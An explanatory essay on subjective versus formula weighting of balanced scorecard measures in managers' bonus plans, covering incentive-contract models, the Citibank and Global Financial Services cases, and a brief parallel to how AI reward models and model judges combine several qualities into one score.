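# Subjective weighting in balanced scorecard bonus plans and its parallel in AI reward models and judges

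## Scorecard bonuses and the ways discretion enters them

A balanced scorecard is a set of financial and nonfinancial measures that a firm uses to assess one of its units. A bank branch's scorecard, for example, might include profit, customer satisfaction, audit results and staff training. Some firms also use the scorecard to set managers' bonuses, which requires combining the measures into one grade or one sum of money. They can specify in advance how much each measure counts, or they can let a supervisor decide at the end of the period, after seeing the results. The second approach is called subjective weighting, or discretionary weighting. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do something similar when they let a trained model grade answers on several qualities at once, without anyone having specified how much each quality counts.

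### Where the scorecard came from

Robert Kaplan, a Harvard Business School professor, and David Norton, a consultant, introduced the balanced scorecard in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992. Kaplan (2010), in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard*, traces it to a 1990 research project on companies that depended heavily on intangible assets, such as employees' skills and customers' loyalty. Ordinary accounts capture these assets poorly. For example, training improves service, which makes customers happier and keeps them, and this eventually raises revenue, but the accounts for the year of the training show its cost and little of the benefit. Kaplan and Norton therefore kept financial results as the final outcome and added three groups of measures that they thought drove it: customers, internal processes, and "learning and growth", which includes employees' skills and information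 systems.

As early as the 1950s, a staff group at General Electric recommended judging the company's divisions on eight measures, only one of them financial. The list included market share, employee attitudes, legal and ethical conduct, and the balance between short-range and long-range goals. According to Kaplan, the company never built these measures into how it managed and rewarded its business units. Courts later convicted several of the units of price-fixing, and their managers blamed headquarters for pressuring them to deliver short-term profits. This is one anecdote from a man with a stake in scorecards, but it illustrates the basic case for linking a scorecard to pay, which is that managers may ignore a measure that doesn't affect their rewards.

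In a contrasting case that Kaplan describes, an executive from Analog Devices, a semiconductor company, said during the 1990 project that every quality measure on his company's scorecard had improved dramatically. The share price had meanwhile fallen by nearly 70 percent in three years. Kaplan attributes this to the company's failure to turn better manufacturing into more sales or higher margins. He and Norton concluded that a scorecard needed customer and financial measures as well as operating ones. That conclusion settles which kinds of measures to include, but not how much profit a firm should be willing to give up for a better customer score.

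### Why pay needs a single number

In *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, the management scholar Marshall Meyer points out that common measures of a firm's performance correlate weakly with each other, and sometimes negatively. This is the reason to have several of them. If customer satisfaction and profit always rose and fell together, a firm could track profit and skip the customer survey. But it also makes it hard to pay people based on a scorecard. To decide whether one employee deserves more than another, a boss has to rank them on a single scale, and the measures often produce different rankings. Meyer thinks that enthusiasm for scorecards hid this problem.

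The financial economist Michael Jensen objected to the whole balanced scorecard approach because it gives managers "a scorecard which gives no score", and so no principled way to make decisions. Kaplan replied that a designer could replace all the instruments in a cockpit with one needle showing a weighted average of arrival time, fuel, altitude and distance from other aircraft, but few passengers would want to fly in that plane, even if the pilot's incentives matched theirs exactly. This seems right for steering, since a pilot can act on a low fuel reading without adding it to the altitude. But it doesn't help with pay, as Kaplan acknowledged. He wrote that a firm that bases bonuses on measured performance must either use a single measure or put weights on several.

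Kaplan had earlier been cautious about linking the scorecard to pay too soon. Lori Calabro, deputy editor of the magazine *CFO*, interviewed Kaplan and Norton around the time of their 2001 book and remarked that firms often hesitate to tie the scorecard to compensation. "They should hesitate," Kaplan replied. He wanted firms to use their measures for several months, or even a year, until they were confident in both the measures and the data, particularly because some scorecard measures are more subjective than others. But in the same interview he listed the link to pay among the features of companies that had used scorecards well.

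Kaplan and Norton (2001) are more positive in *Transforming the Balanced Scorecard from Performance Measurement to Strategic Management*. They report that most organizations connect the scorecard to incentive pay, typically after managing with it for a year, and that executives first need to know that managers cannot easily manipulate the measures. Some plans use as many as 25 measures. They also cite a survey of 214 companies by the consulting firm Mercer, in which 88 percent of respondents considered the link to rewards effective. This is weak support because the survey recorded companies' opinions of their own pay plans, not whether performance improved.

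Meyer objects that Kaplan treats the problem as entirely a search for the right measures. Even with perfect data, a firm would still have to reduce several dimensions of performance to one. He also doubts that the right measures stay right for long. A pilot knows what an aircraft has to do to complete its flight, but the performance a firm needs to compete can change overnight.

### Fixed weights, open weights and the choice of a winner

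Under a formula plan, the firm fixes the measures, weights and payouts before the period begins. Under subjective weighting, the firm may still fix the measures in advance, but the supervisor chooses the weights after seeing the results. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two managers have scores out of 100 for financial results, customer satisfaction and control (whether the unit follows the firm's procedures and passes its audits).

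| | Financial | Customer | Control | Overall, equal weights | Overall, weights of 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 78 |
| Manager B | 60 | 85 | 75 | 73.3 | 68 |

The overall score is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. With 60 percent on financial results and 20 percent on each of the others, A gets 54 + 10 + 14 = 78 and B gets 36 + 17 + 15 = 68. With equal weights, B wins by 3.3 points. The measurements are the same under both weightings, and neither calculation contains an error.

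It is easy to find where the winner changes. A is 30 points ahead of B on financial results, 35 behind on customers and 5 behind on control, so A's overall lead is

30 × (financial weight) − 35 × (customer weight) − 5 × (control weight).

If the customer and control weights are equal, the two managers tie at 72 when the financial weight is 40 percent. A supervisor could easily defend a financial weight of 45 percent, which puts A ahead, or one of 35 percent, which puts B ahead.

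If A had beaten B on all three measures, any set of positive weights would have put A first. The weights affect who wins only when the measures disagree. Meyer finds that measures often disagree, so a supervisor who is free to set the weights can often influence who comes first.

A stated weight can mislead, because a measure's effect on a ranking also depends on how widely people's scores on it vary. In the last column of the same sum, control has a weight of 20 percent, but the two managers' control scores are 5 points apart, so it changes the gap between their totals by 1 point. The customer measure has the same weight and changes the gap by 7. Meyer argues that measures tend to lose this variation with use, sometimes rapidly, and calls this the "use-it-and-lose-it" principle. A firm could keep the customer survey at 20 percent for years while the survey gradually stopped affecting anyone's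 bonus.

Using a weighted sum also means assuming that enough strength in one area makes up for any weakness in another. Kaplan doubts this for intangible assets, whose value he describes as multiplicative rather than additive. A new sales strategy might need new training, new databases and a new pay plan, and he thinks that leaving out just one of them could make it fail. If he is right, no fixed set of weights describes a manager's contribution very well, and a supervisor who looks at the whole pattern might do better, though supervisors may not use their discretion that way.

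### Meyer's dilemma

Meyer describes a dilemma in how firms combine the measures. People will game a formula, but if the firm combines the measures subjectively, they won't understand how their measured performance connects to their pay.

In the example, the published weights of 60/20/20 make one extra point on financial results worth as much as three on customer satisfaction. Manager A can work out that cutting counter staff raises the bonus as long as the customer score drops by less than three points for each financial point gained. The firm may not have wanted that trade. Meyer claims more broadly that people work to improve whatever the firm measures, even where this differs from what the firm wants, and he compares it to teaching to the test.

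Now suppose the supervisor chooses the weights at the end of the year. Manager A can't do this calculation in advance, which removes one way of gaming the plan. But A also can't tell whether a month spent on customer complaints will count for anything. If the bonus is low, A can't check whether the reason was the complaints, the profit or the supervisor's mood.

Kaplan and Norton quote Brian Baker, an executive at the oil company Mobil, who approved of employees calculating their bonuses. He said that people got the scorecard out and worked out how much money they would get, and that Mobil could not have achieved the same focus on the scorecard without the link to pay. Meyer would presumably worry about the same behavior. They could both be right, since employees direct their effort toward whatever the formula contains. Baker's account is good evidence that pay got people's attention, but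 it doesn't show whether they were attending to things that made Mobil better off.

Leaving the weights off a scorecard probably doesn't make it neutral or resolve the dilemma. *Interpreting the balanced scorecard* (Rich, 2007) found that managers do not consider all the measures on a scorecard equally, and that they apply their own weights if none are provided. They were also unlikely to use every available measure. So a firm that doesn't choose weights still ends up with some, and may not know what they are.

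### Three kinds of discretion

Choosing weights is only one of the ways in which a supervisor's judgment can enter a bonus. Malle (2010), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation*, a review of the empirical research, takes a list of three from the accounting researcher Woods:

- The supervisor rates something by judgment, such as how well a manager develops junior staff. The score itself is an opinion.
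- The supervisor decides how much each objective measure counts. The scores may be hard numbers that anyone could check, and the opinion lies in how they are combined.
- The supervisor pays for something that is not among the plan's measures, for example by raising the bonus of a manager whose branch lost a month of business to a flood.

The rest of this discussion is mainly about how weights are chosen. *Subjective Weighting Under Organisational Interdependence Conditions* (2012) treats flexibility in weighting as one of several forms of subjectivity. These forms need different remedies. Better surveys and audits can replace a vague rating with a number, but they don't stop a supervisor who has excellent measures from giving nearly all the weight to one of them.

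Malle also identifies what the various definitions of subjective evaluation have in common. The supervisor makes the judgment after the fact, only the supervisor and the employee can observe it, and no outsider can verify it or enforce it in court. Open weights fit this description even when the scores themselves can be verified. An auditor could confirm every score in the table above and still be unable to say whether A or B deserved the larger bonus, because the plan contains no weighting rule that the supervisor could have broken.

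In practice the three kinds of discretion are hard to tell apart. A supervisor who wants A to win can put more weight on profit, raise A's customer rating, or excuse that rating on the ground that A had a hard year. All three could produce the same bonus.

### A teaching case: Citibank

Business students study this problem in Simons and Davila's *Citibank: Performance Evaluation* (1997), a Harvard Business School case set in the United States in 1996. The case is meant for class discussion and describes one manager's evaluation, so it is not evidence of how supervisors usually behave.

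Khan's (2007) lecture notes from the MIT Sloan School of Management, *15.963 Managerial Accounting and Control*, describe McGaran, who manages a Citibank branch in the financial district of Los Angeles. His profits are about 19 percent above a target that his area manager considered aggressive, and revenue has grown in every line of business, but his customer satisfaction scores are poor. Those scores matter because Citibank's California strategy rests on a high level of service, and the bank introduced the scorecard partly to give employees a broader and longer-term view. Supervisors grade managers as below par, at par or above par, and bonuses are 0, 15 or 30 percent. The scorecard does not specify how much profit makes up for a given level of customer dissatisfaction.

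There is a decent case for being lenient about the customer score. Khan asks whether 25 surveys can represent a branch's customers, and whether the survey should cover cash machines and telephone banking, which a branch manager doesn't control. If the score were the share of satisfied customers, and the true share were 70 percent, a survey of 25 people would give a result of 60 percent or below, or 80 percent or above, more than a third of the time. McGaran's customers are also demanding, and competitors are less than a block away.

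The argument for taking the score seriously is more interesting, I think, because it explains how high profits and bad service could go together. A branch can save money by cutting service while relying on the whole bank's reputation. If its customers come and go, the damage may take years to show up in revenue, and by then the manager may have been promoted and left the problem to a successor. On this view, the customer score contains information that the profit figure doesn't yet reflect. Khan thinks this is likely at McGaran's branch, though the growth in revenue counts somewhat against it. Khan also answers the complaint about cash machines by pointing out that every branch has them, so they can't explain why this one did badly.

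The area manager nevertheless appears to give the poor scores little weight. Khan suspects this is because of how the bank judges the manager's own performance, but admits that the case offers no evidence for it. She oversees 31 branches, so one branch's unhappy customers barely affect her own results. She also gave McGaran a par rating on customer satisfaction in two quarters, which Khan treats as a sign of managers bending the rules to get around a rigid grading scale. A more senior executive may then have to break the rule on above-par ratings to give McGaran one.

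Khan's lesson is that someone will eventually need a single score, and will combine the measures by an implicit rule if there is no explicit one. The notes recommend stating the weights, replacing the three grades with a continuous scale, and holding back part of any large bonus in a "bonus bank" that pays out over time. For McGaran, though, Khan suggests overriding the system by rating him above par overall but limiting his bonus to 20 percent instead of 30. The advice is therefore to use more discretion this year but move close to a formula plan in the future. Firms that try open weights, including the one in the multiyear field study by Ittner, Larcker and Meyer that Martin summarizes, are also pulled toward both formulas and discretion.

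### Reward models and model judges

Two common tools in AI development also reduce several qualities to one judgment. Developers train a reward model on comparisons that people or other models have made between AI outputs. The reward model then gives each output a single score, which developers use to train another model.

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of AI systems. The prompt may include a rubric, a written list of criteria with or without stated weights.

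Choosing between managers A and B is like choosing between two answers to a medical question, one more accurate and the other clearer and more careful about risks. In both cases, the result depends on the weights. A developer can write weights into a judge's rubric, much as a firm can write them into a formula plan, but a reward model learns its weights in training, and no supervisor chooses them.

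## Why a firm might leave the weights open: the economic models

The economic case for leaving the weights open starts from a formula plan that pays for only part of a manager's job. Robert Gibbons, an economist at MIT, and Kaplan set out a small model of this problem in *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (2015) and credit it to Feltham and Xie.

### A measure that misses part of the job

A manager divides effort between two activities, say selling (a₁) and looking after existing customers (a₂). The manager's contribution to the firm and the manager's measured performance are

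value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + chance

measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + chance.

No auditor or court could verify the value, so the firm can't write a contract on it. It can write one on the measure, and it pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit measured. Gibbons and Kaplan give the best bonus rate as

b = (|f| / |g|) cos θ.

Here f and g are arrows with coordinates (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), |f| and |g| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. If the arrows point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the measure rewards the two activities in the proportions the firm wants. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the firm should pay no bonus.

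Gibbons and Kaplan skip the derivation, but it is short if effort costs the manager ½(a₁² + a₂²), the form that Budde (2007) uses in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*. The firm and the manager care only about average payoffs, so random variation does not affect the result.

1. One more unit of selling earns the manager bg₁ and costs a₁, so the manager stops at a₁ = bg₁. In the same way, a₂ = bg₂.
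2. The surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, is then b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²).
3. The firm can adjust the salary to keep whatever the manager doesn't need in order to stay, so it chooses b to make the surplus as large as possible. This gives b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²). The top of the fraction equals |f||g| cos θ and the bottom equals |g|², which is the formula above.

Substituting this rate into step 2 gives a surplus of ½|f|² cos² θ, compared with ½|f|² for a contract on value itself. The squared cosine is therefore the share of the possible surplus that the firm can get by using the measure, and Budde uses it as an index of how well a set of measures fits the firm's aim.

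Suppose selling and service are equally valuable, f = (1, 1), but the measure picks up only selling, g = (1, 0). The best rate is 1. The manager then puts one unit of effort into selling and none into service, for a value of 1, a cost of 0.5 and a surplus of 0.5. If the contract paid for value directly, the manager would do one unit of each, for a value of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. Raising the rate on the sales measure to 2 wouldn't close the gap, because the manager would sell twice as much but the value of 2 would only equal the cost of 2. Measuring sales more precisely wouldn't help either, because g would still point in a different direction from f.

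Real cases can be worse than this because some actions raise the measure but destroy value. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) recalls that Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs customers authorized. The mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the commissions in 1992, when California officials were already preparing to close its repair business in the state.

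### When a balanced set of measures is enough

Adding a second measure fully solves the problem in the example. If a customer score measures only service, (0, 1), and the firm pays a rate of 1 on each measure, the manager does one unit of each activity and the full surplus of 1 is available.

Budde generalizes this by calling a set of measures balanced if the manager cannot change one measure without also changing another measure or the firm's value. Sales alone are not balanced, because shifting a unit of effort from service to selling raises sales without changing the firm's value. Adding the customer score fixes this, because the same shift lowers that score. If no measure in the set is redundant, balance means that the firm's value is a weighted sum of the measures, so a formula with those weights gives the manager exactly the right incentives. Budde proves this for managers who don't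 mind risk. He also proves that every measure in such a set must carry some weight.

Kaplan and Norton worried that a formula plan could pay a large bonus to someone who did very well on a few objectives and badly on the rest. Budde finds no theoretical support for this worry when the set of measures is balanced and the weights are right. Lopsided results would then come from luck rather than from managers neglecting part of the job.

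That defense of the formula depends on two conditions that firms may not meet. First, someone has to know the right weights, which means knowing how much each activity adds to value. Meyer's doubts about whether the right measures stay right also apply to the weights. Second, a court has to be able to verify every measure, which is the condition Budde examines. Accounting rules help a court verify the profit figure, but nothing similar exists for a survey of customers or employees. If the firm has to leave the survey out of the contract, the remaining measures no longer match its aim, and the bonus again rewards only part of the job.

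### Letting judgment fill the gap

Gibbons and Kaplan write down a pay plan that includes judgment as well as a formula:

pay = salary + bp + B(y) + β(σ)p.

The term bp is the formula bonus on the measure p. B(y) is a discretionary bonus for the manager's overall contribution y. In the last term, σ is the circumstances that the firm and the manager both observe but couldn't prove in court, and β(σ) is the extra weight p receives in those circumstances. This term is subjective weighting, which Gibbons and Kaplan call "informal weights on formal measures". They think the parties might prefer it to B(y) when only the boss can see y, because everyone can at least see the numbers and the circumstances.

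Baker and colleagues work out what such a weight should be. In their model, the same effort moves the measure a lot in some periods and hardly at all in others. The worker knows which kind of period it is before choosing how hard to work, and the supervisor learns it afterwards. Suppose the measure responds to effort half as strongly as average in half of all periods, and one and a half times as strongly in the rest. The best fixed rate in their model is 1/(1 + variance). The variance here is 0.25, so the rate is 0.8. The worker then supplies 40 percent of the ideal effort when the measure responds weakly and 120 percent when it responds strongly. The firm gets 80 percent of the possible surplus.

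A supervisor who can tell the periods apart afterwards can do better by paying a rate of 2 in the first kind of period and two-thirds in the second, which makes effort ideal in both. So sales should count for more in a year when good selling barely showed up in the figures, and for less in a year when the figures came easily. To do this, the supervisor needs only the existing measure and some knowledge of how much good selling affected it that year.

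Baker and colleagues describe the resulting agreement as deliberately vague. Both sides know exactly how the firm measures performance, but they have only an unwritten understanding of how it will reward the result. The model assumes the supervisor has perfect hindsight, which Baker and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice.

### Why a manager would believe the promise

A supervisor who can choose the weights can also choose weights that produce no bonus. Baker and colleagues therefore ask when a firm would keep an unwritten promise. They assume that a worker whom the firm has cheated once never trusts such a promise again. The firm then keeps its word only if the future value of being trusted is at least as large as the bonus:

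V / r ≥ bonus, or V ≥ r × bonus,

where V is the yearly surplus that the firm gets from the arrangement and r is the interest rate. Dividing by r converts a yearly amount that goes on forever, starting next year, into its value today.

If the promised bonus is 10 and the surplus is 1.5 a year, then at an interest rate of 10 percent the future surplus is worth 15 today, so the firm pays. At 20 percent it is worth 7.5, so the firm would keep the 10, and the worker, who expects this, never believes the promise. The cutoff is 15 percent. The chance that the relationship will end has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the true rate is 5 percent and there is a 10 percent chance each year that the manager leaves or the firm shuts the unit, the effective rate is (0.05 + 0.10)/0.90, or nearly 17 percent, which is too high for the worker to believe the promise.

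Whether the firm keeps its promise also depends on what it could do after losing trust. If it could fall back on a formula plan that earned 0.8 a year, breaking the promise would cost it only 0.7 a year. At 10 percent interest, that yearly loss is worth 7 today, less than the bonus of 10. A fairly good formula can therefore prevent the firm from credibly promising a discretionary bonus, even where discretion would have worked better. But if the formula would lose money on its own, the firm has no fallback, and a better formula makes its promises more believable by making the relationship more valuable. Raising the relationship's surplus from 0.9 to 1.2 a year raises its value from 9 to 12, enough to support the bonus.

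Baker and colleagues see this second effect at Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment. Its workers got about half their pay from piece rates and the rest from a year-end bonus that depended on supervisors' ratings. The bonuses came to about twice the company's net income after taxes, enough to tempt any firm to withhold them. But productivity was more than twice the industry average, so Lincoln had a lot to lose by doing so. Supervisors also counted output in their ratings, although the piece rate already paid for it, which let them correct the piece rate. The case fits the model well, but Lincoln is a famous success and was not chosen at random.

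A written rate also reduces how much the worker has to take on trust. In the example with two kinds of period, the firm could write the lower rate of two-thirds into the contract and let the supervisor add one and a third when the measure had responded weakly. Baker and colleagues show that if even that promise were too large to believe, the firm should raise the written rate further and accept some excess effort in the easy periods.

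Budde disputes the claim that a good formula drives out discretion. In his example, selling and service are equally valuable, one verifiable measure counts selling twice and service once, and an unverifiable measure counts only service. A formula based on the verifiable measure achieves 0.9 of a possible surplus of 1. If the firm used only a discretionary bonus, the bonus would have to be 1 to cover the manager's effort, and the firm would keep its promise to pay only at interest rates up to 10 percent. If the firm keeps the formula and uses discretion only for what the formula misses, the bonus needs to be only 0.1, and the firm would keep its promise at rates up to 100 percent. This is a good argument for mixed plans. However, Budde assumes the supervisor knows exactly how the manager affects every measure, which he admits is optimistic. Without that knowledge, the supervisor couldn't target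 the small bonus so precisely.

### Bonus pools

A firm can also make discretion believable without relying on patience, by committing to a total bonus for a group of managers and deciding only how to divide it. *Discretion in Managerial Bonus Pools* (Ederhof, Rajan and Reichelstein, 2010) reviews models of this arrangement. If a firm promises two managers up to 10 each, it can save 20 by rating both mediocre. If it must pay out a pool of 20 in full, a low rating for one manager only moves money to the other. Ederhof and colleagues credit Baiman and Rajan (1995) with showing that a firm can use unverifiable information in this way.

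The health insurer Aetna had a plan of roughly this kind in 2007. Stated weights determined the size of the pool: 55 percent on financial performance, 16 percent each on health cost management and profitable growth, and 13 percent on "constituent focus". A board committee then divided the pool among the executives after a subjective review of each one.

A fixed pool removes the firm's reason to underpay the group, but it gives the supervisor dividing it no reason to get the shares right. In the earlier example of managers A and B, the supervisor could still favor A by choosing a financial weight of 45 percent instead of 35, without changing the firm's total payout. Pools also expose managers to one another's luck, since A's share falls when B has a good year for reasons neither controlled.

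### Private evaluations and compressed pay

In the model of unwritten promises, the worker sees the same performance as the firm and so knows when the firm has broken its promise. *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) finds that when evaluations are subjective, pay under the best contract varies less between good and bad performance than it would under a contract using verifiable measures.

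If a bad evaluation saves the firm money, and only the firm knows the true evaluation, it will always report a bad one. To keep the firm honest, the plan must make its total cost the same whatever it reports. With a single manager and no bonus pool, any money the manager loses after a bad report must therefore go to an outsider or be wasted. That loss is a real cost of the plan, so the firm will want to impose it as rarely as it can.

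An invented example shows where the penalty should go. A manager who works hard gets the worst rating 5 percent of the time and the second-worst 15 percent of the time. A manager who slacks gets the worst rating 25 percent of the time and the second-worst 30 percent of the time. The firm wants slacking to cost the manager 2 on average.

| Penalty attached to | Extra chance of it when slacking | Penalty needed | Average waste when the manager works hard |
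|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rating | 20 points | 10 | 0.5 |
| Second-worst rating | 15 points | 13.3 | 2 |

Penalizing the worst rating costs a quarter as much, because a hard worker rarely gets it. Under MacLeod's contract, as Ederhof and colleagues describe it, the manager receives the full bonus unless the evaluation is the lowest possible one. A supervisor who gives nearly everyone the same bonus might therefore be following the best available plan rather than avoiding an awkward conversation.

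Firms rarely give withheld bonuses to strangers, which makes the contract look unrealistic. Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, notes that many economists read the wasted money as a metaphor for conflict. He proposes a random payment instead. Rather than pay a badly rated manager 90 and discard 10, the firm might pay 60 or 140 with equal chances. The average cost is still 100, so the firm gains nothing by lying, but a manager who dislikes risk enough values the gamble at only 90. Stock options could serve as the random payment. In Lang's version, the firm still pays a high wage after every evaluation except the worst.

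*Discretionary Bonuses as a Feedback Mechanism* explains compression differently. In its model, a boss privately observes performance partway through a project and pays a bonus to make the feedback believable. In equilibrium, the boss doesn't fully separate good performance from bad.

### Agreeing inside the firm on how to judge

Lang also finds that the waste can shrink when managers understand what the firm wants. If a manager's own assessment tends to match the boss's, the contract can impose the risky payment only when the two disagree. In some cases this eliminates the cost of relying on opinion. A firm would therefore have a reason to explain its objectives even to a manager with only one task.

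Gibbons and Kaplan reach a similar conclusion by arguing that the main benefit of a scorecard may come from the process of building it. Managers who argue over which measures to include also work out how they will use them, and what they will do when events don't follow the plan. Outsiders could supply better measures, but the managers would then lack that shared understanding. Their evidence is again Brian Baker of Mobil, who said that a competitor couldn't make Mobil's scorecard work because the competitor hadn't gone through the hours of effort behind it. Gibbons and Kaplan call this part of their essay speculative, and they have no formal model of it. But it offers an explanation of how both sides might come to share an unwritten understanding of when a measure should count for more, which the formal models simply assume.

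### Supervisors with favorites

So far the danger has been a firm that wants to save money. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, look instead at a supervisor who spends the firm's money and cares who gets it. The supervisor values a subordinate's pay at η per dollar, where η is positive for people the supervisor likes and negative for people the supervisor dislikes. Each point in the supervisor's report changes the subordinate's pay by τ. The firm also has some information of its own, and it fines the supervisor ½λ times the square of the gap between the two. The supervisor gains ητ from each point of exaggeration, and the expected fine rises with the exaggeration, so the chosen bias is

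bias = ητ / λ.

Doubling the pay that depends on the report doubles the bias. Each point of bias also adds twice as much pay, so the favorite's undeserved pay, which is τ times the bias, quadruples. Stronger incentives therefore make the reports they rely on less accurate. The firm also uses these reports to assign people to jobs, so its assignments get worse.

Monitoring limits bias but also compresses ratings. A supervisor who expects the firm to check a report will try to guess what the firm has seen. If differences in talent and errors of observation are equally large, the best guess is halfway between what the supervisor saw and what everyone expected. With an expected score of 70, someone who looked like a 90 gets an 80, and someone who looked like a 50 gets a 60. Even a supervisor with no favorites does this. In their earlier working paper, Prendergast and Topel (1993) warn that direct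 monitoring can also create "yes men".

Firms may respond by weakening incentives and relying more on factors a supervisor can't distort, such as seniority, even where these carry less information. But favoritism can also help the firm. Supervisors enjoy having power over pay, so the firm may want to give them more of it if they will accept lower salaries in return. Prendergast and Topel show that this result can reverse once supervisors dislike risk or have to choose how hard to work themselves.

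Their supervisor distorts a report rather than a weight, but favoritism seems easier to hide in open weights. The firm can check a suspicious customer rating against a survey. If the plan never specified a financial weight, however, the firm has nothing to check a weight of 45 percent against, so the fine for bias would be close to zero.

### What records from firms could test

Several predictions follow that pay records and ratings could contradict:

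- Weights should vary with circumstances. A measure should count for less where managers can raise it without adding value, and no useful measure should drop out altogether. Supervisors who put nearly all the weight on profit in every branch would be hard to reconcile with this.
- Firms should use less discretion as working relationships lose value. Baker and colleagues point to IBM, which gave up its lifetime-employment policy as its prospects worsened and moved toward explicit measures for each business unit.
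- They should also use less as supervisors know less. Baker and colleagues cite a teaching case about a composite law firm, whose three founders at first divided the profits entirely at their own discretion. The firm grew, an elected committee took over, and partners became unhappy with subjective evaluation. The firm then adopted guidelines based on data such as billable hours, but the committee left the weights unstated so that partners wouldn't work to a formula. Partners still worried that the committee knew too little to judge them, and complained that the system wasn't objective enough.
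- If MacLeod is right about compression, bonuses should be nearly equal except at the very bottom. If supervisors are guessing at what the firm knows, ratings should bunch toward the middle from both ends, and more so where supervisors observe performance poorly.
- Favoritism should increase with the money that depends on a rating, and decrease where the firm has independent information.

In MacLeod's model, people who expect unfair evaluations also perform worse. He warns that a study comparing pay among equally good performers will therefore understate discrimination, because the performance figures already reflect part of the harm.

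All these predictions assume that the evaluator weights measures by the information they contain. In Baker and colleagues' model, the supervisor knows how easy each result was to achieve. In MacLeod's model, a worse rating is stronger evidence of slacking. Even Prendergast and Topel's biased supervisor first draws the statistically correct conclusion, then exaggerates it. If supervisors instead give weight to whatever is familiar, financial or easy to compare, open weights could do worse than a formula even in a firm that keeps every promise and whose supervisors have no favorites.

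## The bank that let supervisors set the weights and then dropped the scorecard

The economic models assume that supervisors weight each measure by how informative it is. *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, 2003) examined what supervisors did at a real bank, which it calls Global Financial Services (GFS), where the bonus plan left the weights to them. According to Martin, supervisors brought in factors that weren't on the scorecard, ignored some measures that were, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favoritism, and GFS eventually abandoned the scorecard.

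Meyer had already described part of this case in a chapter of Neely's *Business Performance Measurement* (2002). The chapter covers the bank's Western region from 1993 through 1996, including the plan that came before subjective weighting. It draws on a 1997 working paper by the same three researchers, so it doesn't independently confirm the later study.

### A formula that employees learned to beat

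GFS started with a formula plan that gave explicit weights to financial and nonfinancial measures and was meant to make the two equally important. The plan was probably PIP, a system whose evolution between 1993 and 1995 Meyer charts in his book. He then presents a balanced scorecard for the bank's US retail operations in 1996.

Employees worked out how to earn large bonuses without improving the bank's profits. In Meyer's words, they were "writing their own bonus checks". To see how this could happen, suppose a plan weights financial and nonfinancial scores equally. A manager who scores 70 on financial measures and 60 on nonfinancial ones gets 65 overall, and so does a manager who scores 40 and 90. If the second manager got the 90 by hurrying staff through training courses, the bank has paid the same bonus for much weaker performance.

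GFS responded by adding hurdles, which were minimum levels of financial results and customer satisfaction that employees had to reach before they received a bonus. In the example, a financial hurdle of 50 would leave the second manager with nothing, as the bank wanted. But hurdles create a new problem for people close to them. A manager with 90 on the nonfinancial measures and 49 on financial results gets no bonus, while one more financial point would earn a bonus based on the overall score of 70. That point is worth far more than any other, so the manager has a strong reason to pull a sale forward from next quarter. A manager with a financial score of 20 has little reason to try at all.

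The hurdles also complicated the formula, and Meyer reports that GFS found it very difficult to explain. This removed much of the formula's benefit, since people can only respond to a published rate if they can work out what it is.

Meyer's account leaves some doubt about how much of this was gaming. A bank would see high bonuses and flat profits if managers were exploiting the formula, but also, for a while, if they were investing in better service. Ittner and Larcker (2000) point out in the *Financial Times* that current financial results may miss the long-term benefits of decisions made now. Including nonfinancial measures only made sense if the bank was willing to pay for some results before they reached the accounts. To tell gaming from investment, GFS would have needed to check whether the branches that earned high bonuses became more profitable in later years.

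Other firms also had difficulty choosing weights in advance. A fixed weight is easy to check against the plan, but the firm may have guessed it. Ittner and Larcker describe a large carmaker that based 40 percent of executive bonuses on warranty repairs, 20 percent on customer surveys, 20 percent on market share and only 20 percent on pre-tax earnings. They call such weights arbitrary and warn that they can lead to considerable error.

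### Supervisors take over the weights

GFS then switched to subjective weighting, and supervisors had to spend a great deal of time combining the measures into an overall evaluation and a bonus. Ittner and Larcker describe an unnamed bank, which may or may not be GFS, that adopted a system with several accounting and nonfinancial measures. Its area directors had spent less than one day a quarter evaluating branch managers, and under the new system they spent six. That is 24 working days a year, or about a tenth of an area director's time. Some of the increase probably came from having more measures to read, regardless of who set the weights.

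Employees remained dissatisfied. According to Meyer, they couldn't understand how the bank determined their pay or whether it was using the right measures. He adds that it was using the wrong nonfinancial ones. Subjective weighting may not have been the only cause of their dissatisfaction. Employees in the region had already been through a formula and a revised formula with hurdles, so this was their third set of rules in about four years. Meyer argues that a good measurement system must change slowly enough for people to keep long-term goals in mind.

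After several quarters of subjective weighting, the scorecard had little balance left, and financial results increasingly determined both evaluations and pay. This defeated the bank's purpose more clearly than any other result, because GFS had introduced the nonfinancial measures to prevent it.

The gradual shift suggests that something changed as supervisors used the plan. If they had thought from the start that only profit mattered, they could have given it most of the weight in the first quarter. They may have lost confidence in the other measures, felt pressure from their own bosses, or grown tired of spending days on a judgment they could make in an afternoon from a few financial figures. Meyer's account doesn't separate these explanations, but the difference matters because better surveys would help only with the first.

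A retail bank should be one of the easier places to make a scorecard work. In his book, Meyer argues that firms can most easily connect nonfinancial measures with financial results when they consist of many nearly identical units that need little coordination, such as chain stores. Bank branches come close to this. They all take deposits and serve customers, so a supervisor can compare them on the same measures. If one unit designed products and another sold them, a supervisor would also have to decide how a month saved in development compares with a point of market share.

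But branches may differ more than they appear to. Meyer's chapter in Neely compares GFS's retail business in an Asian city with a local competitor. The competitor knew what its customers wanted, set rigid service standards and relentlessly removed any cost those standards didn't require. GFS couldn't copy this because its customers had different requirements. If customer requirements also differ from branch to branch, the same customer score means different things at different branches, and a supervisor who knows the branches could improve on a single set of weights. This was a reasonable argument for letting supervisors choose the weights, however they then used that freedom.

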